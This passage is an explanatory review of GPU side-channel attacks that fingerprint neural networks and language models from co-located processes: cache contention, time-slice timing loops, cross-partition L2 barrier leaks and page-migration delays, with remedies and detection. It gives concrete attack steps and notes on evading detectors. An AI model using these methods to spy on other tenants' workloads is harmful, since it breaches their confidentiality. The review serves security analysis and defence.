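Even a perfect sequence would have left out much of the architecture. The classifier had labels only for convolution, pooling, loading data and saving data, and none for fully connected layers. The sequence that Cieslewicz treated as correct for VGG-16 contains 14 convolutions and six pooling layers, while the published design has 13 and five. The compiler's changes to the network probably explain the difference. The attack also didn't recover filter sizes, channel counts or the shortcuts in the ResNets.

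Cieslewicz tested the effect of noise by adding random variation to the recorded traces. The error rate rose to 0.108 at a noise level of 20%. Random variation tends to average out over 150 traces, but interference from another app that uses memory in long bursts might not, and the thesis reports no test with such an app.

The experiment also gave the observer two kinds of help that a real attacker might lack. Cieslewicz modified the program that ran the victim's network to signal to the observer when the network was running. The observer also had two isolated CPU cores, on which the operating system ran nothing else. Isolating cores on Linux normally requires an administrator. The thesis describes isolation as an optional way to reduce noise, but the main results depend on it.

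### The L2 cache of another GPU

*Spy in the GPU-box* used an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server with eight Tesla P100 GPUs connected by NVLink. A program on one GPU can store data in the memory of another GPU directly connected to it. The researchers found that the GPU holding the data also caches it in its own L2. A spy on a second GPU can therefore compete for space in the victim's L2 cache without running anything on the victim's GPU.

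The spy needs only a clock to check whether its data are still in that cache. In the researchers' tests of communication between two cooperating programs, reads took about 630 clock cycles when the data were still there and 950 when they were not. The cache has 2,048 sets of 16 lines each, with 128 bytes per line, for a total of 4 MB. To monitor a set, the spy fills it with 16 lines of its own data and keeps re-reading them.

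The victim trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers monitored half of the cache's sets and compared four sizes of the hidden layer:

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Average number of misses |
|---|---|
| 64 | 5,653 |
| 128 | 6,846 |
| 256 | 8,744 |
| 512 | 10,197 |

The misses clearly increase with the number of neurons, but slowly. With eight times as many neurons, the spy recorded less than twice as many misses. If the trend holds between the tested sizes, adding 10% more neurons to the 256-neuron layer would raise the count by only 2 or 3%.

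Whether a spy could detect such a small change depends on how much the count varies between runs. The paper doesn't report this variation, how many runs were averaged, or an accuracy for identifying the number of neurons. The researchers call the result preliminary and say they had little time for it while revising the paper. Their often-quoted accuracy of 99.91% comes from a separate test, in which a classifier distinguished six programs, such as matrix multiplication and a histogram, in 7,200 test recordings.

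The networks were also small enough to fit in the cache. With the usual 784 inputs and 10 outputs for MNIST, the largest has about 407,000 weights, or 1.6 MB. A single large layer of VGG-16 could displace everything in a 4 MB cache, so the spy, like MoSConS, would have to rely more on how the misses vary over time. The researchers' recordings showed some of this variation, including the boundary between two passes through the training data.

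The researchers didn't test whether a spy could infer the neuron count while programs besides the spy and victim were running. They suggested that a spy could keep other programs off the SMs by occupying the spare capacity, but acknowledged that this would be harder when spying on a victim than when two programs cooperate.

### What observers outside the victim's GPU can show

Neither Cieslewicz nor the DGX-1 study placed the spy on the victim's GPU, but their results show that a network's layers change the demand on shared memory and caches enough for a spy on another processor to detect by timing. A spy on the same GPU might not get an equally clear signal.

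Cieslewicz's observer takes several readings during a convolution because the CPU keeps working while the GPU runs the victim. A time-sliced spy, however, can take a reading only after the victim's turn, so it can't measure its memory speed falling and recovering while a layer runs.

MPS removes this interruption, but the spy's measurements then add to the contention they are meant to detect. The DGX-1 spy reduced this added contention by storing its timing records on its own GPU.

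### Why thousands of threads blur a cache signal

The number of threads on a GPU makes detailed cache measurements difficult. A P100 has 56 SMs with up to 2,048 threads each, about 115,000 in total. Han and Talbot (2026) explain in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* that a single load instruction can access up to 32 addresses, one for each thread in a warp, and these can lie in 32 different cache lines. If every SM issued one such load, they could touch 1,792 lines. The P100's L2 cache holds 32,768 lines, so fewer than 20 rounds of these loads could replace its entire contents.

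If the spy reads the 16 lines of one set one after another, at 630 cycles each, a check takes about 10,000 cycles, or 7 microseconds at 1.4 GHz. The P100's memory can deliver about 5 MB in that time, more than the cache holds, so a busy victim could refill the cache before the spy has finished checking one set. Most sets would then show activity whichever layer was running.

Time slicing makes this worse. In a 2 ms turn, the victim could read almost 1.5 GB from memory, more than 300 times the capacity of the cache. The spy would learn almost nothing from finding that the victim used a particular cache set at some point during the turn.

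The pattern of activity across sets also changes from run to run. Warps advance at different speeds, so the victim's threads don't access memory in a fixed order. The spy's data can also occupy different physical sets each time. The DGX-1 researchers found that this could make their recordings of the same program differ, although data within a memory page stayed in consecutive sets.

All this makes it hard to trace connections between layers through their addresses, but the spy can still estimate a layer's size from the total number of misses.

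### Later results on a single GPU

No published study appears to have reconstructed a network's architecture by timing caches from another process on the same GPU. Mohammadi and colleagues review cache attacks on network architectures, and their leading example is *Cache Telepathy*, in which the attacker and victim share a CPU.

Several later studies time memory from the victim's own GPU, but with other targets. For example, in *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) exploited a protection against Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts memory by accessing nearby rows very frequently. When programs access one bank of a memory chip too often, the chip refreshes the rows at risk, which delays every program using that bank. A spy running under MPS bypassed the L2 cache and measured these delays in 64 banks.

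The researchers recorded 20 GPU programs 100 times each and identified them with F1 scores between 88.6% and 95.4% on four consumer graphics cards. The programs came from general benchmark collections, and one multiplied matrices, which is the main operation in many neural networks. A network would probably leave a recognisable trace too, but the researchers didn't test whether the trace would reveal its layers.

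Han and Talbot studied contention inside a single SM, in the unit that handles almost all of its memory instructions. Under MPS, two cooperating programs used this contention to send 20 million bits per second on a V100 and 44 million on an H100. The effect therefore persists on newer hardware. But a cooperating sender deliberately makes its signal easy to read, and the study didn't try to infer a neural network's architecture.

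In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closer to identifying networks, though without measuring contention. They read the utilization of the GPU's image decoder while the victim trained AlexNet or one of three ResNets. Networks with more layers take longer to process each batch, so they need new images less often and the decoder is less busy. Unlike contention timing, which needs only a clock, this method depends on a utilization figure from NVIDIA's software.

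Two other recent attacks use the spy's own speed to learn about the victim's data, but neither recovers the network's architecture. *SLAC* (2026) monitors the GPU of an Apple chip from its CPU, through a cache they share. It recovers connections in the data given to a graph neural network, and the inputs and outputs of a language model. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), Song, Cao and colleagues ran the spy on one GPU and a language model on another. The spy timed its own reads from the server's main memory to estimate the length of the model's answers. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the actual lengths.

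Song and colleagues' measurements also show why a drop in speed can be hard to interpret. When both moved data at 4 GB/s, a victim that used a large region of main memory delayed the spy's reads by about 80 nanoseconds more than one that kept reusing a small region, probably because accessing more pages requires more address look-ups, which also use the memory. An observer that treated all delay as a measure of data volume would therefore overestimate the traffic of a program that spread its accesses widely.

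The attack also depended on the victim sending data to main memory continuously. It failed on about a third of new victim processes, where the spy couldn't separate one request from the next. It got no useful information from a production system that transferred data in short bursts.

On partitioned GPUs, *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, attacks MIG's division of the L2 cache, while *PAGE404*, by Nazaraliyev and colleagues, uses page-migration delays. A spy that times the GPU's scheduler measures how long the victim's turns last, so it doesn't need to compete for any particular cache or memory channel.

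## Timing the GPU's scheduler

Under time slicing, the GPU runs the spy and the victim in turn, so the spy can learn about the victim from how long it waits between turns. TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, an attack Kim and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, measures this wait. It doesn't need performance counters or contention for a cache or memory channel. In tests on three graphics cards, it identified which of 20 image networks the victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4%.

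### Finding the limit of a time slice

The spy needs a clock that keeps running while the victim is using the GPU. Some earlier attacks kept time with a counting GPU thread or the GPU's own clock, but on NVIDIA's Ada Lovelace chips both stop during another program's time slice. Kim and colleagues instead used CUDA events, which are markers that a program places in its queue before and after a kernel. CUDA reports the time between the markers with a resolution of half a microsecond, including any time when another program was running.

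Between the markers, the spy runs an empty loop in a single thread. The loop reads no data from memory, so the victim's use of the caches hardly affects it, and any large delay must come from waiting for a turn on the GPU.

To find the longest possible slice, the researchers timed loops of 0.5 to 10 ms, in steps of 0.5 ms, on an RTX 3080. They timed each length 50 times with the GPU otherwise idle, and 50 times while another program repeatedly multiplied matrices in kernels of about 1.8 ms. Loops of up to 2 ms took the same time in both cases. Loops of 2.5 to 4 ms took about 2 ms longer when the other program was running, and the delay grew again at 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 ms.

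These regular steps show how long a program can run before the GPU switches to another. A loop that fits into one slice finishes without interruption. A longer loop has to wait for the other program before it can continue, and every further 2 ms of looping adds another wait. In a finer test, with steps of 0.1 ms, the first interruption came at 2.1 ms. The result was the same when the loop ran alongside a graphics program that drew a rotating square, and the RTX 2080 Ti and RTX 4090 had the same limit.

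Gilman and Walls (2021), in *Characterizing Concurrency Mechanisms for NVIDIA GPUs under Deep Learning Workloads*, had already measured slices of about 2 ms on an RTX 3090. They described the slices as fixed in length, while Kim and colleagues found that a slice can be shorter. The two results are compatible if a program uses its whole slice unless it runs out of work first.

Gilman and Walls also found that when two programs together needed more registers than the GPU had, the second one crashed, even though the two never ran at the same time. A spy with a single thread is unlikely to cause a crash that would expose it.

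### What one reading contains

On the RTX 3080, the spy's loop lasts 2.5 ms, slightly longer than the limit. The GPU interrupts it after about 2.1 ms, runs the victim for one slice, and then lets the spy finish the remaining 0.4 ms. The victim's slice is sandwiched between the two parts of the loop, and the total time is:

reading = spy's loop + victim's slice + overhead

The overhead is about 0.2 ms for each interruption. If the victim has 0.5 ms of work, the reading is 2.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.2 ms. If the victim uses a full slice of 2.1 ms, the reading is 4.8 ms. The attacker can therefore estimate the length of the victim's slice by subtracting 2.7 ms from the reading.

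Kim and colleagues also tried longer loops, which the GPU interrupts more than once:

| Spy's loop | Victim slices in one reading | Reading if each slice has 0.5 ms of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 ms | 1 | 3.2 ms |
| 4.5 ms | 2 | 5.9 ms |
| 6.5 ms | 3 | 8.6 ms |

The longer loops were less useful because each reading adds several slices together. With a 4.5 ms loop, for example, victim slices of 0.5 and 1.5 ms produce the same reading as two slices of 1 ms.

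Even the 2.5 ms loop gives ambiguous readings when a victim's kernel is too long for one time slice. The GPU splits a 3 ms kernel into parts of about 2.1 and 0.9 ms. The spy reads 4.8 ms if it measures the longer part and 3.6 ms if it measures the shorter one.

### Why the readings do not show the layers

A reading gives only the length of the victim's slice, not what ran in it, and many slices contain several layers. Gilman and Walls timed each kernel while training common image networks on their RTX 3090. In ResNet-152, kernels longer than 1 ms took up only 6.7% of the running time. The rest went to kernels short enough for at least two to fit into a slice. In VGG-19, the longer kernels took up 41.6% of the time, so many of its slices would also hold more than one kernel.

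Long layers cause the opposite problem. On the hypothetical GPU used earlier for VGG-16, the second convolution takes 11.8 ms for 32 images and fills about six slices. Each full slice gives a reading of about 4.8 ms, whatever operation is running. The reading falls only when the victim runs out of work before its slice ends. This does not necessarily happen at the boundary between two layers, because a program can queue many kernels in advance.

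The spy probably also misses some slices completely. After one loop finishes, the GPU can run the victim again while the spy's CPU code prepares the next loop, and no reading covers that slice.

MoSConS tried to label the operation behind each set of counter values. TIMESLICE-SANDWICH has only one duration per reading, so it identifies a model by comparing the pattern of many readings with patterns recorded from known models. It therefore can't reconstruct an unknown model.

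### The 20-model experiment

The candidates were eight VGG networks, eight from the ResNet family and its variants, and four versions of ShuffleNet V2, a design that reduces the amount of computation. Their readings differed in several ways:

- VGG-13 has two more layers than VGG-11, and its pattern included longer runs of readings around 4.5 ms.
- Adding batch normalisation to VGG-13 produced extra readings between 3 and 4 ms.
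- Most ResNet readings were between 4.5 and 5 ms, which suggests that these networks usually filled their slices.
- The ShuffleNet versions have the same number of layers but different numbers of filters. Their patterns had similar lengths but different values.

The victim trained each network in PyTorch on 4,000 images from ImageNet. Kim and colleagues counted each pass through these images as one sample and recorded 100 passes per model for profiling. They report 20,000 profiling samples, but 100 passes for each of 20 models make 2,000, so the larger figure is probably a mistake.

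The classifier was an LSTM with two layers of 128 units, and it gave each of the 20 models a probability. The researchers tested it on 50 new passes per model with the images used for profiling, and on another 50 with different ImageNet images.

| GPU | F1 score, same images | F1 score, different images |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 94.9% | 94.0% |
| RTX 3080 | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| RTX 4090 | 95.8% | 94.4% |

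A random guess would be right 5% of the time. Changing the images lowered the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's data.

The experiment doesn't show how well the attack works when other parts of the training job change. For example, Kim and colleagues report no test in which the victim's batch size differed from the one in the profiling runs. Halving the batch from 32 to 16 images would shorten VGG-16's second convolution from about six slices to three, which could easily cause errors in a classifier trained only on the larger batch. An attacker could profile every model at several batch sizes, but the list of candidates would grow quickly.

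The paper also gives only averages over the 20 models, which could hide confusion between similar networks. If the classifier always identified 18 of them correctly but could only guess between the other two, its average recall would still be 95%.

### Background programs

When more than two programs take turns, the spy waits through the slices of all the others. A victim slice of 1 ms and a background slice of 0.5 ms delay the spy about as much as a victim slice of 1.5 ms alone.

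Kim and colleagues tested this on the RTX 4090, using the same images for profiling and attack. They added one, two or three copies of a program from the Rodinia suite that solves systems of linear equations. The table gives the F1 scores:

| Copies during profiling | 1 copy during the attack | 2 copies during the attack | 3 copies during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.0% | 75.4% | 50.2% |
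| 2 | 69.5% | 82.8% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 61.9% | 78.3% | 87.8% |

The average was 85.9% when the number of copies matched, about ten points below the score without background programs, and 67.7% when it didn't. The abstract's figure of 73.7% for noisy conditions is the average of all nine combinations. Even the worst result, 50.2%, is far better than guessing, though the attacker would still be wrong about half the time.

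The background programs probably added fairly little noise. If one of them and the victim had both used a full slice, the reading would have been about 7.1 ms. The researchers discarded readings above 5.3 ms, which made up only 0.08% of the total, so the background programs must usually have run very briefly. A second training job, which could fill its slices for hours, would be a harder test.

An attacker might estimate the noise before choosing a classifier. Kim and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, shows ordinary users how many processes are active and how busy the GPU is, but they didn't test this approach. It would work only if the background programs behaved like those in the profiling runs and didn't start or stop during the attack.

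### Where the result applies

Like other fingerprinting attacks, this one works only for networks on its list of candidates. Kim and colleagues also used the same type of GPU for profiling and attack, and didn't train a classifier on one card and use it on another.

All the victim networks were being trained. As with MoSConS, a network that only runs inference would be harder to track, because its passes are short and irregularly spaced. Its kernels are also shorter. Gilman and Walls ran trained networks on single inputs and found a negligible number of kernels longer than 1 ms.

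MPS prevents the attack on neural networks because programs that share an MPS server don't take turns. In the researchers' test, the matrix program no longer interrupted the spy's loop with MPS on. Graphics programs can't run under MPS, so the GPU still alternates between them and the spy. This allowed the same spy to identify with 93.6% accuracy which of 200 websites a user had opened in Chrome.

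Kim and colleagues don't expect the attack to work from a web page, because the browser's compiler would remove the empty loop and the browser's timers may not include the victim's slices. AMD and Intel GPUs also use time slicing, with a default slice of 5 ms on Intel's, but the researchers tested only NVIDIA cards.

The three cards were also consumer models, while cloud operators mostly share data-center GPUs. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, November 2026) closed part of this gap by adapting the published timing code to an A100. The victim was a language model that was answering requests rather than being trained. It acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, and had hidden instructions either to ask for approval before consequential actions or to proceed without it.

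In the main test, the spy correctly inferred which of these two instructions was in force 94.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model was a mixture of experts, which runs only a few of its many parts on each piece of text. The instruction affected which parts ran and therefore how long the model took.

These results show that the timing loop works on a data-center GPU and during inference. They don't show that it can identify an architecture there, because the attacker already knew the model and had profiled both instructions on the exact tasks the victim would perform. The experiments also had no third program running on the GPU.

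### Coarser timers and different slices

Kim and colleagues discuss several remedies but did not test any. The simplest is to restrict CUDA events or make their timing less precise. The useful readings range from about 2.7 to 4.8 ms, so rounding to the nearest 0.1 ms would still leave more than 20 distinct values. Rounding to the nearest 5 ms would hide nearly all the differences between readings, but it would also make events useless to developers timing short kernels.

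The researchers warn that an attacker could switch to another timer. The CPU's clock is an obvious candidate because it keeps running during the victim's slice. Starting a kernel from the CPU adds a variable delay, but this would probably be small compared with differences of up to 2 ms between readings.

Changing the slice length would disrupt a spy whose loop depends on the 2.1 ms limit. If the limit rose to 3 ms, a 2.5 ms loop would finish within one slice and its readings would contain nothing about the victim. If the limit fell to 1 ms, the GPU would interrupt the loop twice, and every reading would combine two of the victim's slices.

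Administrators can already do this on some systems:

- On NVIDIA's chips for cars, a privileged program can set the slices of other programs, with a minimum of 1 ms, according to NVIDIA's *Tegra GPU Scheduling Improvements*.
- Kubernetes' *time slicing* lists four settings for NVIDIA GPUs: default, short, medium and long.
- For virtual machines that share a GPU, some schedulers accept slices of 1 to 30 ms, according to NVIDIA's *Changing Scheduling Behavior for Time-Sliced vGPUs and MIG-Backed, Time-Sliced vGPUs*.

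Changing the limit once would not help for long, because the attacker could search for the new one the same way. The fine search on the RTX 3080 took 550 measurements of less than 5 ms each, or under three seconds in total. The attacker would then have to profile the candidates again with the new setting, but could do that on another machine. Frequent, unpredictable changes would be more effective, since they would also make the attacker's recordings out of date.

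Much longer slices would give the spy less detail. A VGG-16 forward pass of about 100 ms would fill only three or four 30 ms slices. But other users would wait longer for their turns, which is a serious drawback for programs that need to respond quickly.

### Equal slices

If every slice had the same length regardless of the victim's work, the spy's readings would all be the same. Kim and colleagues suggest doing this in Kubernetes by giving each application the same number of replicas. They assume a replica corresponds to a slice of fixed length.

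Contrary to this assumption, the number of replicas doesn't control the schedule, according to NVIDIA's documentation. Equalising the number of replicas would probably leave the leak unchanged, because a victim with little work could still end its time slice early.

NVIDIA's software for virtual machines offers a more promising version of the idea. NVIDIA's *Scheduling Policies* describes how each of its three policies divides GPU time. The last column below is inferred from those descriptions, since neither Kim and colleagues nor NVIDIA reports testing the policies against this attack.

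| Policy | Who gets the time that a virtual machine doesn't use? | What would the spy's wait depend on? |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort (default) | Other virtual machines | How much work the victim has |
| Equal share | Nobody | How many virtual machines are running |
| Fixed share | Nobody | Very little |

In an example log that NVIDIA provides for three virtual machines under equal share, the slices last between 2.078 and 2.086 ms. With one victim and slices like these, a spy with a 2.5 ms loop would measure about 4.8 ms whether the victim had 0.5 ms of work or 2 ms. But a victim with 0.5 ms of work would leave the GPU idle for about three-quarters of its slice, and operators share GPUs to avoid such idle time.

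Equal time slices would hide only the schedule. Context switches would still leave traces in performance counters, and a spy could still learn about the victim from the small caches that store recent address translations. Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) used these caches to attack virtual machines that take turns on one GPU, in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*. The victim's activity changes what the caches hold, and the spy can check them on its next turn. The attack identified websites on another customer's virtual desktop with up to 91% accuracy. NVIDIA decided that the issue was not a bug but said it would improve the isolation of these caches in newer GPUs.

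### Separate partitions

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings of Kim and colleagues but told them that such leaks are hard to eliminate without a large loss of performance. It advised users with very sensitive work to keep untrusted programs off their GPU, or to isolate them with features such as MIG.

Partitioning is the only one of these remedies that has been tested directly against the timing loop. Kim and colleagues didn't test it because their consumer cards don't support MIG. Fu and colleagues placed one spy in the victim's partition of an A100 and another in a neighbouring partition. In one set of tests, the spy in the victim's partition correctly inferred the hidden instruction 47 times out of 48. The spy in the neighbouring partition found no sign that the victim was active.

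This protection is lost if two customers take turns within one partition, and MIG doesn't stop every other kind of leak.

### Detecting the spy

Existing detectors for side-channel attacks monitor hardware events such as cache misses, because most attacks cause unusually many of them, but an empty loop causes very few. Kim and colleagues suggest, but didn't build, a detector that looks for the loop's launch pattern, since few legitimate programs repeatedly run the same single-threaded kernel for exactly the same time. A spy could probably avoid a simple version of this detector by varying its loop or adding ordinary computation, though this would make its readings noisier.

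The victim's slowdown is another possible sign. Kim and colleagues report no measurement of it, but Fu and colleagues compared different pauses between the spy's loops:

| Pause between loops | Spy's accuracy | How many times longer the victim took |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 4.7 |
| 1 ms | 94.8% | 3.0 |
| 5 ms | 58.3% | 1.5 |

A spy that pauses for 5 ms disturbs the victim much less, but its accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing. At least for this task, the attacker can't easily get a clear signal without being noticed. Longer pauses might work for identifying one of 20 models during training, because the differences between models are larger and the victim repeats its work.

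Equal turns alone would only about double the victim's running time, so they don't fully explain the slowdown with no pause. The language model launched many short pieces of work, and it probably lost its turn whenever its queue was briefly empty. A training job that keeps its queue full should lose less time, so the attack on training may be harder to notice than these figures suggest.

A slow job doesn't prove that someone is spying, since users of a time-sliced GPU have no guaranteed share of it, as AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* warns. A large slowdown would be more suspicious if the other program sharing the GPU did almost no work, but to see this the operator would have to measure each program separately. According to NVIDIA, its standard tool for exporting GPU measurements can't link them to individual containers when Kubernetes uses time slicing.

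## Identifying language models on shared and partitioned GPUs

In two studies from 2026, a spy program identified which of 20 language models a victim program was running, although the two were in separate MIG partitions of the GPU. Gu and colleagues detected the victim's kernel launches on an H100. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev and colleagues timed how long the spy's own memory pages took to move from CPU to GPU memory on NVIDIA's GH200. Both attacks pick a model from a list and do not recover the layers of an unknown one.

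### How a language model uses the GPU

The transformer blocks in a language model are nearly identical, so a spy would find it harder than with VGG-16 to work out a layer's position from its memory traffic. But the spy would also have less to recover, because the dimensions of one block and the number of blocks determine most of the architecture.

The model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one pass, using fairly few, long kernels. During decoding, it produces one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through all the blocks. Decoding launches many short kernels and spends most of its time reading weights from memory. When Gu and colleagues ran GPT-Neo 1.3B, a single request launched about 19,000 kernels.

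Decoding repeats the same kernels for every token, so a spy gets many chances to observe them, as it does during training. But the number of repetitions depends on the length of the answer, so two recordings of the same model can differ greatly in length. The attacker therefore has to profile each model with a range of prompts.

Language models also need memory that grows as they work. For every token so far, each block stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, so that later tokens can refer back to it. The size of this key-value (KV) cache follows from a simple formula:

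bytes per token = 2 × number of blocks × numbers per key × bytes per number

A hypothetical model with 32 blocks, 1,024 numbers per key and two bytes per number needs about 131 KB of cache per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would fill 13 GB, while the smallest partition of a 40 GB A100 has only 5 GB. Some systems therefore keep part of the cache, or part of the weights, in the CPU's memory. Data moving between the partition and the CPU passes through hardware and software that other partitions also use.

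### What MIG partitions still share

Researchers had found gaps in how MIG divides the hardware before 2026. For example, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, found that MIG doesn't divide the last-level translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores recent translations from a program's addresses to physical ones. Two cooperating programs could therefore communicate across partitions.

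*Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) studied how the same problem affects performance. Each entry in this TLB can hold translations for 16 pages of 64 KB, but programs in other partitions often displace an entry before the GPU has used all 16 places, which slows the programs down. The paper proposes a design that uses the entries more fully and improves performance by an average of 30.2%. Its results support the security finding, since programs in different partitions can slow each other through the TLB only if the partitions share it.

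Gu and colleagues report that the TLB attack could also identify a victim's convolutional network, but only while the victim was loading it. They add that NVIDIA says it has mitigated this leak on Hopper GPUs, which include the H100.

Partitions also share the PCIe link to the CPU. Miao and colleagues built channels between MIG partitions using parts of the GPU outside the SMs. Gu and colleagues point out that attacks on the PCIe link need a victim that moves a lot of data over it, because it is training or because its model doesn't fit in GPU memory. A model that fits and only answers requests uses the link very little.

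Power readings can also leak information between partitions. In a side experiment to PolicySniff, Fu and colleagues ran a program in one A100 partition that encoded a message by alternating between heavy arithmetic and idling in half-second steps. An observer in a neighbouring partition recovered all 25,920 bits by reading the power consumption of the whole card. However, the program sent this signal deliberately, at two bits per second. A language model launches thousands of kernels per second, so the experiment doesn't show that power readings could reveal its architecture.

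### Detecting kernel launches from another partition

Gu and colleagues found a leak in the L2 cache itself, even though MIG gives each partition separate banks. Memory barriers, instructions that make a thread finish its earlier memory operations before it starts new ones, cause the leak. On an H100, launching a kernel triggers barriers that affect the L2 banks of every partition. These barriers briefly delay some of another user's reads without displacing that user's data.

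The researchers first noticed the effect in performance counters. They profiled a kernel that only counted upwards, and it generated about 2,000 L2 requests when the other partition was idle. When a program in the other partition launched kernels continuously, the profiler attributed about 43,000 requests to the same kernel. On this GPU, a user who can read only their own kernels' counters can therefore detect activity in another partition.

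Because NVIDIA's drivers block ordinary users from reading the counters by default, Gu and colleagues also looked for a timing signal. One type of load instruction took about 0.7% longer (roughly 11 clock cycles in 1,570) while the other partition was launching kernels. Their spy program detects this small difference by running the instruction in thousands of threads at once and averaging the times.

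The spy took a reading every 0.2 ms for three seconds while the victim answered a prompt. The researchers recorded 300 such traces for each of 20 language models, using varied prompts. A neural network trained on the traces identified the model with an F1 score of 94.3%. The models differ in how many kernels they launch and how long each kernel runs, so each model has a recognisable pattern of spacing between launches.

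The attack depends on the GPU generation. The effect was the same on an H200, but on the older A30 and A100, kernel launches didn't trigger barriers across partitions and the attack failed. NVIDIA told the researchers that its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation, which weakens the signal. When the researchers tested the underlying channel while two other programs launched 3,000 kernels per second, its capacity fell from 1.57 to 0.77 kilobits per second. They didn't report how well the spy identified models under those conditions.

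### Timing page migration on the GH200

*PAGE404*, released in October 2026, exploits a feature of the GH200, which combines an Arm-based CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, but more slowly than its own. The hardware therefore counts how often the GPU accesses each region of CPU memory, and the driver moves heavily used pages to the GPU's memory.

These tallies are called access counters. They are different from the performance counters that earlier spies used:

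| | Performance counters | Migration access counters |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | Events such as cache misses and executed instructions | The GPU's accesses to regions of CPU memory |
| What they are for | Helping developers find slow code | Deciding which pages to move to the GPU |
| How a spy uses them | It reads their values | It observes whether and when its own page moves |
| Does NVIDIA's 2019 restriction stop the spy? | By default, yes | No |

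The spy in *PAGE404* needs only ordinary user permissions. To take one reading, it goes through these steps:

1. It accesses one of its own pages in CPU memory 256 times, which is the default threshold for moving a page.
2. The GPU notifies the driver that the page has reached the threshold.
3. The driver works through its waiting notifications and orders the hardware to copy the page.
4. The spy keeps reading the page until the reads become faster, which shows that the page has arrived in GPU memory.
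5. It moves on to a new page, because a page that has already moved can't trigger another migration.

The reading is the number of extra accesses the spy makes before the page moves. On an otherwise idle machine, this is usually 20 to 30. The driver runs on the CPU and serves every partition, so the number rises when the driver is busy with the victim's requests. Allocating or freeing memory can hold a lock that the migration needs. The migration also has to wait behind any page faults already in the same queue. Launching a kernel or starting or ending a program also affects the delay.

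The spy thus measures how the victim uses the driver, not how much arithmetic a layer does or how much data it moves. Two models with different layers could produce similar traces if they called the driver in the same way, and one model could produce different traces under two versions of the software.

Taking many readings also requires a lot of memory. The driver tries to predict which pages a program will need and moves neighbouring pages early, which would spoil the spy's later readings, so the spy skips every second 64 KB page. If it never reuses a page, a recording with 120,000 readings uses about 16 GB of address space. An operator could notice a program that keeps moving gigabytes of otherwise unused data to the GPU, though some legitimate programs also work through large amounts of CPU memory.

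### A second leak through the access counters

Nazaraliyev and colleagues also showed that MIG doesn't divide the access counters. The GPU has 256 of them, in eight sets of 32, and each covers 2 MB of CPU memory. In their test, one program accessed a page 254 times and then paused while a second program accessed many other pages. The first program then made two more accesses, which would normally have moved its page.

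Once the second program had used about 360 to 380 pages, the first program's page usually stayed where it was, because the GPU had reassigned that page's counter. The result was the same whether the two programs ran on an undivided GPU or in separate partitions.

A spy can use this to detect which sets of counters a victim is using. The researchers distinguished ten small programs this way, with an F1 score of 94.5%. But they had modified all ten to keep their data in CPU memory, since a program that uses only GPU memory doesn't change the access counters. They didn't try this method on language models, which they identified using only the migration delay.

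### Twenty models on one machine

For the language-model test, the victim and the spy each had their own MIG partition. The 20 candidate models came from Hugging Face, a public model repository, and included small versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-Neo. The researchers recorded 100 traces for each model and tested five classifiers with fivefold cross-validation. The F1 scores ranged from 91.9% to 93.7%, so the choice of classifier made little difference.

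| | Gu and colleagues | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | H100 | GH200 |
| What the spy times | Reads from its own L2 cache banks | The movement of its own pages |
| What affects the timing | The victim's kernel launches | The victim's use of the shared driver |
| Candidate models | 20 | 20 |
| Traces per model | 300 | 100 |
| Length of each trace | 3 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Best F1 score | 94.3% | 93.7% |
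| Accuracy when trained at one provider and tested at another | Not tested | 72% |

The attacks have similar F1 scores but may not be equally useful. Gu and colleagues' spy recognises a model while the model answers prompts. In *PAGE404*, the victim's program starts during the recording, and the example traces highlight the startup pattern. If *PAGE404*'s classifier relies mainly on that pattern, the spy has to be running when the server starts or restarts. A company's server may load a model once and then answer requests for weeks.

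The candidate models had no more than about three billion parameters. Models this small can fit in a MIG partition, whereas a large commercial model may need several whole GPUs. Gu and colleagues expect partitions to serve lightly used models that answer one request at a time. The results are therefore most relevant to an organisation that runs its own small model on rented hardware.

Two of the candidates, Luth-0.6B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B, have the same layers but different weights, because the first is a fine-tuned version of the second. *PAGE404* gives only averages over all 20 models, which could hide confusion between these two. Such a mistake wouldn't matter to an attacker who wanted only the architecture, but it would matter to one who wanted to know what the model was for, such as answering in a particular language.

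The driver's delay is also an unstable signal. When two cooperating programs used it to send messages, they succeeded in only about half of their runs, because the researchers couldn't easily control how busy the driver was. Other tenants would make the signal even less stable. The spy could also distinguish 25 benchmark programs that ran on the CPU alone, with an F1 score of up to 89.0%. CPU programs are therefore possible victims too, but unrelated CPU work can also disturb a recording of a language model. The paper reports no test of model identification with a third tenant.

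### Training at one provider and testing at another

Nazaraliyev and colleagues also trained a classifier on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on one at Lambda, a commercial cloud provider. The two machines had different versions of the GPU driver and of CUDA. The researchers used 80 traces per model for training and 20 for testing. The classifier correctly identified the model in 72% of the 400 test traces, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

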